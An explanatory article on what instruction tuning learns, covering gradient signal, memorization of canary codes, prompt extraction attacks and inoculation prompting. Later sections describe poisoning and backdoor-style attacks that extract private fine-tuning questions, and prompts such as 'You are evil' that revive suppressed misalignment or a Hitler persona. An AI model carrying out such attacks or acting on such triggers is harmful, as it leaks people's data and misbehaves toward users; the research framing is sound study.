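A small loss does not imply a small gradient, so we also compute the gradient. A simplified model of the first word has two adjustable numbers. A bias sets the general preference for French over English, and a weight *w* adds to the score for French only when the request is for French. The weight starts at zero, and the bias starts at its best value for a model that ignores requests. The error in the score for French is then 0.1 on English examples and −0.9 on French ones. The gradient for the bias is the average of these errors, 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the bias does not change. Only the French examples contribute to the gradient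 for *w*, which averages 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09.

So training raises *w*, but slowly. The gradient would be −0.25 if half of the requests were for French, about −0.01 if 1 percent were, and zero if none were. Averaging the loss over 30 words divides each figure by 30. In this toy model the gradient always points the same way, so enough training would teach the model to follow the request. In a real model, the same weights also help predict the other 29 words, whose gradients are noisy and much larger in total.

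A base model has also been trained on many texts in which a mention of French precedes French text, so it may already use the request to some degree. The remaining error is then smaller and the gradient weaker because the model has less left to learn.

### How teacher forcing hides the need for the instruction

In the translation example, teacher forcing means the model needs the request to predict only the first of the 30 words. This is not a problem if that word is easy to work out, as it is when the request names the language, but it can be a serious one when choosing the word takes several steps of reasoning.

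Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task that isolates this difficulty. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central node. It lists the connections in random order and names a goal at the end of one path. The response lists the nodes from the center to the goal. In instruction-tuning terms, the graph resembles the input and the goal resembles the instruction.

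Only the choice of the first node depends on the goal. After that, each node on the path has only one outward connection, so a model given the previous correct node can look up the next one. With five equally likely paths, ignoring the goal adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, to the loss, all of it at the first node's token.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models with different architectures, including GPT-2 Large and Mamba, on 200,000 such graphs until the models fit the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same size and shape, the models did about as well as random guessing, finding the right path about one time in five when there were five paths. They had learned to continue a path but not to choose the right one. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

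Two changes to the training support this explanation. The first hid the earlier response tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. This solved the task on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data. The second change, writing the path backward from the goal, worked much better. Each step, including the first, is then a simple lookup, so even models trained from scratch could learn the task.

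*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarizes the problem as too little gradient signal for the crucial early token. The error at that token is large while the model is guessing, but the later tokens don't help the model learn to predict it. If the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt alone, every node on it would provide evidence about how to trace a route from the goal. Under teacher forcing, the model learns the later nodes by a shortcut, so it has to learn the whole procedure from only the first node.

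Singh and colleagues point out a related risk in their own training. They kept a stronger model's reasoning in the context but computed the loss only on the final answer. Since the reasoning could contain the answer, the model might learn to find it there instead of working it out.

The graph task is deliberately extreme, and most instructions are much easier to act on. The result is most relevant to requests where the beginning of the response has to anticipate the end, such as a story that must build to a particular last line. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories suffer from this problem but did not test it.

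### Measurements of the instruction's contribution

Researchers can estimate how much a prompt helps predict a response in real data by computing the probability of each response token with and without the prompt. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) did this in *T-SHIRT* for Alpaca-GPT-4, a set of 52,000 examples with responses written by GPT-4. The prompt changed the log-probability by 0.01 or less for about 22 percent of response tokens when measured with GPT-2, and for about 28 percent with either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B. In one of their examples, an answer about a famous scientist, "Einstein" follows "Albert" and is easy to predict from the earlier words of the response, whatever the question was.

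This comparison removes the whole prompt, whereas the instruction term removes only the instruction and keeps the input. The share of tokens that barely depend on the instruction alone is therefore probably higher. Still, more than 70 percent of tokens changed by more than 0.01. That threshold is low, but the result shows that the prompt influences more than the first word. The measurements are also sensitive to wording. Replacing "average" with "mean" in one request sharply changed a score that Fu and colleagues computed from the same log-probabilities.

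Fu and colleagues developed that score to improve on an older one for selecting training data. The older score is the response's perplexity with the prompt divided by its perplexity without it, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Higher values count as better, as long as they stay below 1. But if the prompt raises every token's log-probability by only 0.01, the score is about 0.99, which is nearly the best possible. Filtering by this score can therefore favor examples in which the response hardly depends on the instruction. Fu and colleagues' score uses only the tokens that the prompt affects most.

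The most direct measurements come from robotics. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image (*x*) and a written instruction (*s*) and produces the robot's movements (*y*). Training scenes often allow only one sensible task. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives the example of a visible drawer, where the instruction will probably be to open or close it.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested how far a model could get without instructions. They trained one on images alone and compared it with a model that also received the instructions, using the four parts of the LIBERO benchmark:

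| Part of LIBERO | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three parts, each scene corresponds to one task, and the instructions made little difference. In Goal, the same scene can call for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and the model without instructions nearly always failed. The limit H(s | x) predicts this pattern.

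The comparison shows when a model can do without instructions, but not whether a model uses the instructions it receives. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tests this by giving trained robot models incorrect instructions or none at all. With these prompts, every model tested on both of the study's benchmarks succeeded at least twice as often on visually clear tasks as on ambiguous ones. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from the models' late layers with over 99 percent accuracy. The models had represented the instruction internally but often did not act on it.

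*APT* (2026) proves that if the image leaves at most a small uncertainty ε about the instruction, using the instruction can lower the best achievable loss by at most ε. The paper also argues, plausibly but without proof, that gradient descent tends to find a policy that ignores the instruction because such a policy is simpler.

The argument probably applies less strongly to language models because it assumes that the part of the model that produces movements starts with random weights. A language model begins instruction tuning with weights that already connect requests and replies in many texts. Researchers test separately how often tuned language models ignore their instructions, by removing or changing the instructions.

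### Answer format and the direction of the gradient

Another way to study the learning signal is to compare the gradients of different examples. If two examples have similar gradients, a training step on one also tends to lower the loss on the other. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked whether this similarity reflects the task or the form of the answer.

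The researchers took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school math, science and the output of computer code, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats. Two formats required a judgment, such as true or false, four required a choice among labeled options, and one required an answer in JSON, a structured data format. The researchers then computed gradients for 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets. The loss covered only the answer, as in ordinary instruction tuning. They left out the weights that represent individual vocabulary items, so that shared answer words could not by themselves make gradients look alike.

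They measured similarity as a cosine, corrected for the variation among examples within each dataset. The cosine is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity was near 0.4 for datasets with different tasks but the same class of answer format. It fell to near 0 when the questions were the same but the classes of format differed, about the same as for datasets that shared neither. The pattern held for eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights, and from early pretraining through later stages of tuning.

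The result matters for data-selection methods such as LESS, which selects instruction-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target benchmark. Kim and colleagues found that its published selections favored the target's answer format. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples answered with a single letter were 3.7 times as common among the selections as in the original pool. Practice with the right format may still improve benchmark scores, but this preference weakens the claim that LESS finds examples of the same underlying skill.

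The experiment provides good evidence that the form of the answer strongly affects the direction of the gradient, but much weaker evidence about instructions. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size, so it cannot show that the instruction's contribution is small. The experiment also never kept the input and answer format fixed while changing only the instruction.

Changing the answer format also changes part of the prompt, since a multiple-choice question, for example, has to list its options. The content that had so little effect on the similarity was mostly the question, which is closer to the input than to the instruction. A request for "true or false", however, is an instruction, so the finding is compatible with a strong signal from instructions about format. A direct test would pair the same inputs with different requests and measure how much of each gradient disappears when the request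 is removed.

### When the signal is strong

The instruction matters most when the same input appears with requests that call for different responses. The translation example can be extended to other mixtures, with the same 30-word response and 24 nats of loss:

| Requests for the same German sentences | Average cost of ignoring the request | Relative to 24 nats |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0 | 0% |
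| 99% English, 1% French | 0.056 nats | 0.2% |
| 90% English, 10% French | 0.325 nats | 1.4% |
| 50% English, 50% French | 0.693 nats | 2.9% |
| Ten languages, equally often | 2.303 nats | 9.6% |

Varying the instructions strengthens this signal only if the requests differ in meaning. FLAN's templates mostly expressed the same task in different words. Ten equally common paraphrases add ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the uncertainty about the instruction, but if they all call for the same response, telling them apart does not lower the loss on that response. Paraphrases may still help the model handle unfamiliar wording. Asking for a translation, a summary and a list of the verbs in the same German sentence would make the response depend more on the request.

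Shorter responses also increase the instruction's share of the loss. If each word of a translation contributes 0.8 nats, the 0.325 nats for the choice between English and French equal 20 percent of the rest of the loss for a two-word translation, compared with 1.4 percent for a 30-word one. Averaging the loss by example would give short responses more weight but would not change the instruction's share within each one.

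Many examples, including nearly half of those in Self-Instruct, have no separate input. In these examples, only the instruction specifies what the response should contain, so a model that ignores it has a high loss. For "Write an essay about school safety", the topic affects words throughout the essay, and the earlier words only partly predict the later ones.

The learning signal can be stronger for some parts of an instruction than for others. If an instruction asks for an essay about school safety in at most 200 words, the topic makes many of the response tokens more predictable, while the word limit mainly affects when the end marker should appear. A model could therefore achieve a low loss on such data while learning much more about topics than about length limits.

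## What masked text leaves in the model

A model learns little from a response it can already work out from the prompt. If an email in the prompt contains a reference number that the reply has to repeat, the model can copy it, so the error is small and training does little to store the number in the weights. This effect can be large, and it may also help explain why adding a sentence to the prompt can limit what a model learns from bad responses.

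### Secret codes in the prompt and the response

A canary is an invented training record that contains a known secret. Researchers add canaries to training data and later try to extract the secrets, to help estimate whether a model would reveal real private information. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used canaries to test how the masked prompt affects what a model memorizes.

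In their simplest setup, models learned to rewrite rough emails in a formal style. Each of 64 canaries had a fictitious sender and a four-digit code. The response always included the code, and the loss covered only the response. The prompt contained the sender's name, the address and the draft email, along with one of four versions of the code. For the code 2893, they would look like this:

| Version | What the prompt contains |
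|---|---|
| Visible | the digits 2, 8, 9, 3 |
| Binary | 00101101001101 |
| Chained fruit | cherry apple kiwi cherry |
| Redacted | a note that the code has been removed |

The fruit version adds each digit to the one before it, keeps the last digit of the sum, and replaces the result with a fruit. As in the binary version, the rule fully determines the code, but the prompt does not explain it.

The researchers trained four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Each canary appeared between 2 and 64 times in a run of 66,176 examples, replacing ordinary emails to keep the amount of training the same. The main test gave the model the email with the code hidden and measured whether the model could supply the code.

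The measure, called exposure, ranks all possible codes by the probability the model gives them:

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

Here *N* is the number of candidates and *r* is the rank of the correct code. With 10,000 candidates, a model that has memorized nothing would typically rank the correct code around 5,000th, for an exposure of 1. A rank of 100 gives 6.6, and a rank of 1 gives the maximum, 13.3. Exposure can reveal weak memorization before the model can write out the code. The researchers measured exact recovery separately.

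When the training prompts showed the code, exposure stayed near the baseline even after 64 appearances. With redacted prompts, Qwen3-1.7B reached a median exposure of 4 after eight appearances. After 16, the median was at the maximum, and the model could often write out the codes. After 64, every model trained on redacted prompts recovered all 64 codes, while those trained on the other three versions recovered none. The binary and fruit versions still left some memory of the codes, with exposure generally between the visible and redacted results.

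The models trained on visible codes had learned to write the codes only when the prompt supplied them. If the researchers put a different code in the prompt, the models wrote that one instead.

The email task was artificial, and the models could already do it fairly well, so Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment on two tasks where tuning improved performance. GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify bank customers' questions, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images, learned to locate items in screenshots. The image canaries used longer codes, such as "PRJ-TQW7-2KMP", and the researchers ranked each against 19,999 decoys.

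| Model and task | Median exposure, visible code | Median exposure, redacted code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions | below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 (maximum) by 16 appearances |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 (maximum) at 4 appearances |

The visible-code result for the bank questions comes from a single run. The screenshot result is particularly strong because, at 128 appearances, the canaries made up 46 percent of all training examples. The model had repeatedly produced each code correctly but still could not recall it.

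### Why the model does not store a code it can copy

The error at each scored token explains most of this pattern. When the prompt is redacted, the model at first cannot know the code, so it gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1. The derivative for that digit's score is −0.9, and the total loss over the four digits is 9.2 nats. If the code is visible and the model gives each digit a probability of 0.99, the derivative is −0.01, about 90 times smaller, and the total loss is 0.04 nats. The model can reduce the larger error in the redacted case only by learning to associate the sender or the email with the code.

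These probabilities are invented, and the link between easy prediction and a small gradient is inferred from the loss. But a separate test supports the assumption that the models could already copy. Before any tuning, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B reproduced all 256 test codes when the prompt gave them in digits. They recovered none from the binary or fruit versions.

The encoded prompts also show the difference between the information in a prompt and what a model can do with it. An encoded prompt fully determines the code, so a perfect model would gain nothing by memorizing the code. But the models didn't know the encodings, so their errors were large at first, and memorizing the codes was one way to reduce them.

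Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the difficulty more finely with the screenshot codes. They showed each canary four times and changed the displayed code by reversing blocks of characters, shifting characters along the alphabet and the digits, or both, with the transformation specified in the instruction. Reversal alone gave median exposures of 1.2 to 1.9, close to those for direct copying. A shift of four places gave a median of 3.05, and combining that shift with a reversal of all eight characters gave 8.76. Redacted codes gave 14.29. Harder transformations generally led to more memorization, although the experiment did not measure difficulty independently.

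If this explanation is right, what a model memorizes should also depend on what it can already do. A model that could already read binary should memorize fewer binary codes, and a model starting from random weights might memorize even visible codes, because it could not yet copy. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest testing both.

### Storing the code under a cue

The binary and fruit models could not write out any of the codes when the prompt hid them, but they had stored more than this suggests. After 64 appearances, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B recovered all 64 training codes when given the encoded versions. The researchers then attached each familiar encoding to a different canary's email. Both models still wrote the code belonging to the encoding in all 64 cases with the fruit version, and in 58 and 53 cases, respectively, with the binary version.

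Tests with new codes mostly rule out that the two models learned to decode. Neither recovered any of 256 new binary codes, and one recovered only four new fruit codes and the other five. They usually got the first digit right, so they had learned part of the conversion or something that approximates it. For the rest, they seem to have memorized which code goes with which encoding. These tests used one training run per condition.

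A masked prompt can keep the model from memorizing text that it can copy from the prompt. But the prompt can also become the cue for a memorized response, in which case testing the model without that cue would miss most of what it has memorized.

The number of repetitions needed for memorization also depends on the rest of the training run. In Qwen3-1.7B, moving eight appearances of the redacted canaries from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised their median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. On the bank questions, the same move raised exposure from 3.68 to 13.29 when the learning rate was constant, but lowered it from 8.76 to 1.32 when the rate decayed toward the end. Adding other, more frequent canaries raised the exposure of screenshot codes seen only once from 4.11 to 6.99. An audit with one set of canaries may therefore be weak evidence about real records. Schwarzschild and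 colleagues warn against treating low exposure of visible codes as a guarantee of privacy.

### Extracting masked prompts

Every secret in the canary experiments also appeared in the response, where it counted toward the loss, but users' questions often appear only in the prompt. These questions can be private or commercially valuable, and someone who obtains them can rebuild the dataset by asking another model for the answers.

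In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied an attack by the provider of an open model. Before releasing the model, the provider trains it to follow a special instruction to repeat a question from its training data that begins with a given word. After a developer tunes the model on private data, the provider uses the same instruction to extract the new questions. When the loss covered all tokens, the attack recovered up to 76.3 percent of 5,000 questions word for word, even though the attacker did not know their opening words.

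Zhang and colleagues tested masking on Qwen2.5-7B with 5,000 examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset. They measured how much of each output's beginning exactly matched a training question. Masking the questions lowered the average match from 29.8 to 5.2 percent, and the best match in ten attempts from 63.5 to 14.3 percent. They conclude that masking makes extraction "infeasible".

The drop is large, but the remaining 5.2 percent is hard to interpret. The attacker supplies the opening word, and many questions begin in similar ways, so some overlap would occur by chance. Identifying any remaining memorization would require comparing the masked model with one that had never trained on the Dolly questions.

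Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, included such a baseline. Their attacker has no control over the original model and can only contribute examples to the tuning data. About 2 percent of the data consisted of poisoned examples, many of which asked for a question on a topic and gave one as the response. After tuning, the attacker requested questions on roughly 400 topics, with an average of 100 outputs per topic. The table shows the percentage of other people's training questions that at least one output reproduced almost word for word:

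| Model and data | Before tuning | All-token loss | All-token loss, poisoned | Response-only loss | Response-only loss, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, math | 0.51 | 1.84 | 6.48 | 1.19 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 0.36 | 2.31 | 2.77 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, math and code | 0.34 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math and code | 0.00 | 1.90 | 6.07 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

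Masking reduced extraction in every comparison but did not eliminate it. Even without poisoning, the response-only models reproduced more training questions than the same models before tuning. Poisoning increased the rate slightly in three of the four cases. In all four, it also increased looser matches, which have the same content in different words.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues report the average overlap of an output with a training question, while Furukawa and Oprea count a question as extracted if any of tens of thousands of outputs comes close to it. The second measure is much more likely to pick up a weak memory or a lucky guess. The studies also use different attacks and data. Math and programming questions often follow standard forms, and responses to them may repeat parts of the question, which puts prompt text into the scored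 part of the example. Tuning on the responses could also make the model better at inventing similar questions. A comparison with similar questions left out of training would show how much of the increase comes from memory.

The comparison with an untuned model matters because a model can guess some private details without being tuned on them. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tried to extract names from German hospital letters by giving the model the preceding text and the first letter of each name. Llama 3.1 8B completed 83 names correctly before tuning and 48 afterward, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B went from 40 to 57. The training library they used can either score or mask the input, so these results don't isolate the effect of masking.

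### The falling probability of the prompt

Most masked prompts become less probable under the tuned model. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, which is mainly about weighting prompt tokens in the loss. They compared the average log-probability per token of training examples from the Tülu-v2 instruction dataset before and after response-only tuning. Prompt probabilities fell in the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral models they examined, while response probabilities, given the prompts, stayed nearly the same except in Mistral.

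Prompt probabilities can fall because the response-only loss does nothing to prevent it. The same weights predict prompts and responses, so changes that improve response predictions can worsen prompt predictions. It is more surprising that the response probabilities stay stable, since training is supposed to raise them. But an average over many tokens can hide a large change in a few important ones, such as the first word of a translation or the end marker.

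Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts prompts less well may also understand them less well, and they connect this to weaker results on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions. The measurement doesn't establish that connection, because a model can give a low probability to the word "Translate" at the start of a request and still translate correctly.

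A lower average also doesn't mean that every prompt becomes harder to extract. Reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward predicting the prompt either, but *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero et al., 2025) found that many training prompts became more probable. The paper compared Qwen2.5 7B with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained from it, and found prompts whose probability had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The trained model could reproduce some questions word for word. The paper doesn't establish the cause. The model may repeat parts of the question in its reasoning, and training may then reinforce that text. The same could happen in instruction tuning when the written responses restate the question.

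### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting uses the prompt to limit what a model learns from flawed responses. If the responses in a dataset are useful but have an unwanted trait, the developer adds a request for that trait to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will learn the useful part of the responses without showing the trait by default.

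Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They tuned models on insecure code with a system message that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant". When they tested the models without a system message, or with one asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the broad misalignment did not appear.

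Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the mechanism with harmless traits. They split 3,372 instructions evenly between training and testing, and trained a model on responses that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts were neutral, the model learned both traits. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful but showed almost none of the added brevity when tested with neutral prompts.

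Their explanation resembles the one for visible codes. If the prompt already makes the model brief, the brief responses cause little error, so training does little to make the model briefer in general. In their simple mathematical model, any change under the training prompt carries over to neutral prompts in a fixed proportion. Suppose brevity runs from 0 to 1 and the training responses have a level of 0.8. A model that starts at 0.2 under a neutral prompt would have to change by 0.6 to match them. If a request for brevity already brings it to 0.7, it has to change by only 0.1. If half of that change carries over, its brevity under neutral prompts rises from 0.2 to just 0.25.

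In the simple model, an inoculation prompt can also be too strong. If the request raised brevity to 0.9, training would lower it toward 0.8, and the language model would become slightly less brief under neutral prompts as well. Wichers and colleagues observed such a case. More generally, a prompt's effect on a trait before training predicted how training with that prompt would change the trait.

Inoculation has also worked outside small experiments. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) cites Anthropic researchers who reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in reinforcement learning for production models, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude.

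### When the trait comes back

Removing the inoculation prompt does not necessarily remove the trait. Tan and colleagues could easily bring back the misalignment in their insecure-code models with the system message "You are evil". A model might obey that message even without the earlier training, but messages about writing code, including an instruction to write secure code, also brought back some misalignment.

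Dubiński and colleagues found similarly unpredictable triggers in a model whose Hitler persona they had suppressed with inoculation. The original inoculation prompt brought the persona back, as did "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Some other triggers shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt.

An invented word can also cause this problem, even though it would not appear in ordinary prompts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested one during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. They placed a new token meaning "quarantine" in several differently worded system messages, aiming to confine the behavior to that token. All three related system messages they tested still made the model more misaligned than the default message did.

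Similarity of wording only partly predicts which prompts will work as triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal states just before it responds, and found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when they produced states closer to those under the inoculation prompt. This measure predicted a trigger's strength better than comparisons of the text alone.

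These failures suggest a second explanation, that the model learns the trait but ties it to the training prompt. If so, any distinctive sentence present throughout training and absent during testing might reduce the trait, even if it isn't an instruction to show the trait. The explanation from reduced error instead requires a sentence that makes the trait more likely before training. Researchers could separate the two by training one model with an inoculation prompt and another with an unrelated sentence of similar length, then testing both with and without their training prompts. Both processes can also operate together. A prompt that only partly brings out a trait leaves some error, which the model can reduce by strengthening the trait under that prompt.

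The encoded canaries are a closer parallel to inoculation than the visible codes are, because the models linked the encoded codes to a cue. An inoculation prompt can also act as a cue. It is probably a much broader one, since the same request accompanies every example and the trait is a general way of behaving rather than four arbitrary digits.

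## Do tuned models use the instruction?

To measure what instructions contribute to training, researchers can remove or corrupt them in the training data and see how much worse the tuned model performs. The drop is often small, but a model can train without useful instructions and still depend on them when someone uses it. Some researchers therefore went too far in 2023 when they took the small drop as a sign that tuned models do not really follow instructions.

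### Training with stripped-down task definitions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned a T5 model with 770 million weights on NatInst-V2, the much larger successor to Natural Instructions, which has 756 training tasks and 119 unseen test tasks. A prompt normally contained a task definition, two solved examples and the input. Kung and Peng reduced the definition to a list of possible answers for classification tasks and deleted it for most other tasks, which ask for free text. Models trained and tested with these simplified definitions scored almost as well as models given the originals, with either 10 or 800 training examples per task.

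A second experiment kept the definition and used a single worked example whose answer was wrong but in the right format. This made almost no difference to the score with up to 50 training examples per task, but with 200, the models trained on correct examples scored slightly higher.

To see where the gains came from, Kung and Peng compared the tuned model with random guessing from the list of possible answers, which is right 42.6 percent of the time. Before tuning, T5 was right 12.8 percent of the time, and only 27 percent of its outputs were on the list. Tuning on one example per task raised these figures to 43 and 97 percent. The model had learned to give an answer of the right form, but its score was about the same as guessing, so it didn't show that the model had learned more. With 200 examples per task, the model was right 52 percent of the time, which guessing doesn't explain.

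Answers in the wrong format can also make a model look less able than it is. T0 scored 34 percent on the same tasks, worse than guessing, because about a third of its outputs were not among the listed answers. When restricted to those answers, it scored 51 percent.

Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, examined the definitions in more detail. They labeled the text of every definition by what it described, such as the input, the output or the meaning of a label. Then they deleted one kind of content throughout the dataset, retrained the model, and tested it on 76 held-out tasks with the same content missing. Two solved examples stayed in every prompt. The scores are ROUGE-L, averaged over three runs:

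| Task definition | BART (400M) | T5 (770M) | T5 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| No secondary details of input or output | 39.8 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| No description of the input | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| No information about labels | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| Words shuffled | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| No definition | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |

Removing the secondary details, which made up 44 percent of the tokens, lowered the score by at most 1.5 points. The label information was only 20 percent of the tokens, but removing it hurt about as much as removing the whole definition.

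Even the list of labels mattered only in tasks whose labels had not appeared in training. Deleting the list lowered performance by 15.9 points in those tasks and had no effect in the others. This fits the earlier point that an instruction matters only when it adds information.

The table also contains evidence that models use definitions. A complete definition raised the score by 1.5 points for the smallest model, 4.0 for the middle one and 9.4 for the largest. Shuffling the definition's words lowered the largest model's score by 5 points, so it was not just responding to familiar terms.

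Yin and colleagues also shortened definitions for models that had trained on complete ones. An algorithm went through each definition and deleted every phrase it could without lowering the score. It removed about 60 percent of the tokens, and the largest model's score rose by around 3 points. Some of that increase comes from the method itself, which keeps only deletions that do no harm on the tasks being tested, but the model clearly didn't need most of the wording.

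Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since most of their models are tiny by current standards and the benchmark consists largely of reformatted academic tasks. When Kung and Peng repeated their main experiment on LLaMA 7B, the simplified definitions lowered scores by about 3 points on both classification and free-text tasks. They note that they did not test larger models or models trained with reinforcement learning, and that the base models may already have understood instructions to some degree.

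### Training on responses alone

Response tuning removes the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction in LIMA's 1,030 examples with an empty string but kept the template, so each example had an empty user turn followed by a good response. The loss is −log p(y) for a response y that follows the empty template, so it gives no information about how responses relate to requests.

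They tested the models with normal requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model chooses the better of two responses, with a correction for length. The opponent was always the same base model with ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, so 50 percent would mean equal quality. They also tuned models on single tasks, this time with the prompts included:

| Tuning data | Llama 2 7B wins | OLMo 7B wins |
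|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School math problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The response-tuned models came fairly close to ordinary tuning without seeing any instructions in training. One possible explanation is that many responses begin by restating the request, so the models would still see the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that slightly under 10 percent of LIMA responses do this. They removed most of the restatements and repeated the experiment with OLMo, and the win rate was still 43.3 percent.

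Their explanation is that the base model already associates requests with suitable responses, but gives all such responses a low probability. They tested this by giving the model an instruction from Alpaca and comparing the probabilities of two responses, the correct one and one written for a different instruction. Base Llama 2 gave the correct response the higher probability 80.4 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4 percent of the time. For OLMo the figures were 74.5 and 74.3 percent. These figures probably understate how well the models match responses to instructions, because longer texts have lower probabilities, so a short response can get the higher probability even if it was written for a different instruction.

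Training on responses alone could be enough to make a model give relevant responses, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model has a 2 percent chance of writing anything that looks like an assistant's response, and that such a response has an 80 percent chance of being about tiramisu. The chance of a relevant response is then 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6 percent. If response tuning raises the 2 percent to 90 percent and the 80 percent doesn't change, the chance of a relevant response becomes 72 percent, even though training has taught the model nothing about which response goes with which request.

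Hewitt and colleagues replaced the training with three handwritten rules that adjust Llama 2's probabilities as it writes. The rules gradually increase the probability that the response ends, penalize repetition, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. The model won 24.4 percent of comparisons with these rules and 2.4 percent without them. None of the rules uses the content of the request, so any connection between request and response must come from the base model.

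An, Kim and Kim, in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, also found that models trained only on responses could answer a wide range of requests. Their models learned to refuse unsafe requests when the training responses included refusals. This fits an earlier finding, summarized in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), that tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, while the knowledge in the response comes from the base model.

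So a substantial part of instruction following is present before instruction tuning begins. Instructions in the training data still seem to help. With only 1,030 examples, ordinary tuning won about 57 percent of the comparisons against response tuning. Some kinds of tuning also fail to bring the ability out, as the chess models show. AlpacaEval measures overall quality, so a judge may prefer a good essay even if it runs 50 words over the limit. If response tuning is worse at teaching precise constraints, the win rate could easily fail to show it.

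### How tuning changes the processing of instructions

Two studies from 2023 found that tuned models process instructions differently from their base models, which suggests that tuning changes more than the style of responses.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, compared attention in LLaMA with attention in two tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna was trained on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The researchers gave each model sentences from science articles, first alone and then after a request to translate or paraphrase them. They measured how much the request changed attention among the sentence's own words, and compared that change with the difference between two nearly identical versions of Vicuna.

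The request changed attention in all the models, including base LLaMA, especially in the early layers. In deeper layers, the effect weakened in LLaMA but strengthened in Alpaca and Vicuna. This difference didn't appear when five random words replaced the request, so it isn't just a reaction to extra text. On sentences without a request, tuning changed attention very little, except in the 13-billion-weight Vicuna.

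The experiment fits the view that tuning strengthens something the base model already has. But the models only processed the sentences and didn't respond to the requests, so the experiment doesn't show that the changed attention leads to better responses.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, looked at responses instead. They defined the importance of a prompt word for a response token as the drop in the token's probability when the word is missing:

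importance = p(token | full context) − p(token | context without the word)

Removing every word in turn would take too long, so they estimated the drop from gradients. They then rescaled the values for each response token and combined them into a score for each prompt word. The score is the sum of the word's values divided by the fourth root of the sum of their fourth powers, which makes it higher when the influence is spread over many tokens. A word with a value of 10 for one response token and 0 for the rest would score 1, while a word with a value of 10 for each of 16 tokens would score 160/20, or 8.

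After a further adjustment to make examples comparable, the average scores for instruction words were:

| Test prompts | LLaMA | Vicuna | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, instruction not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
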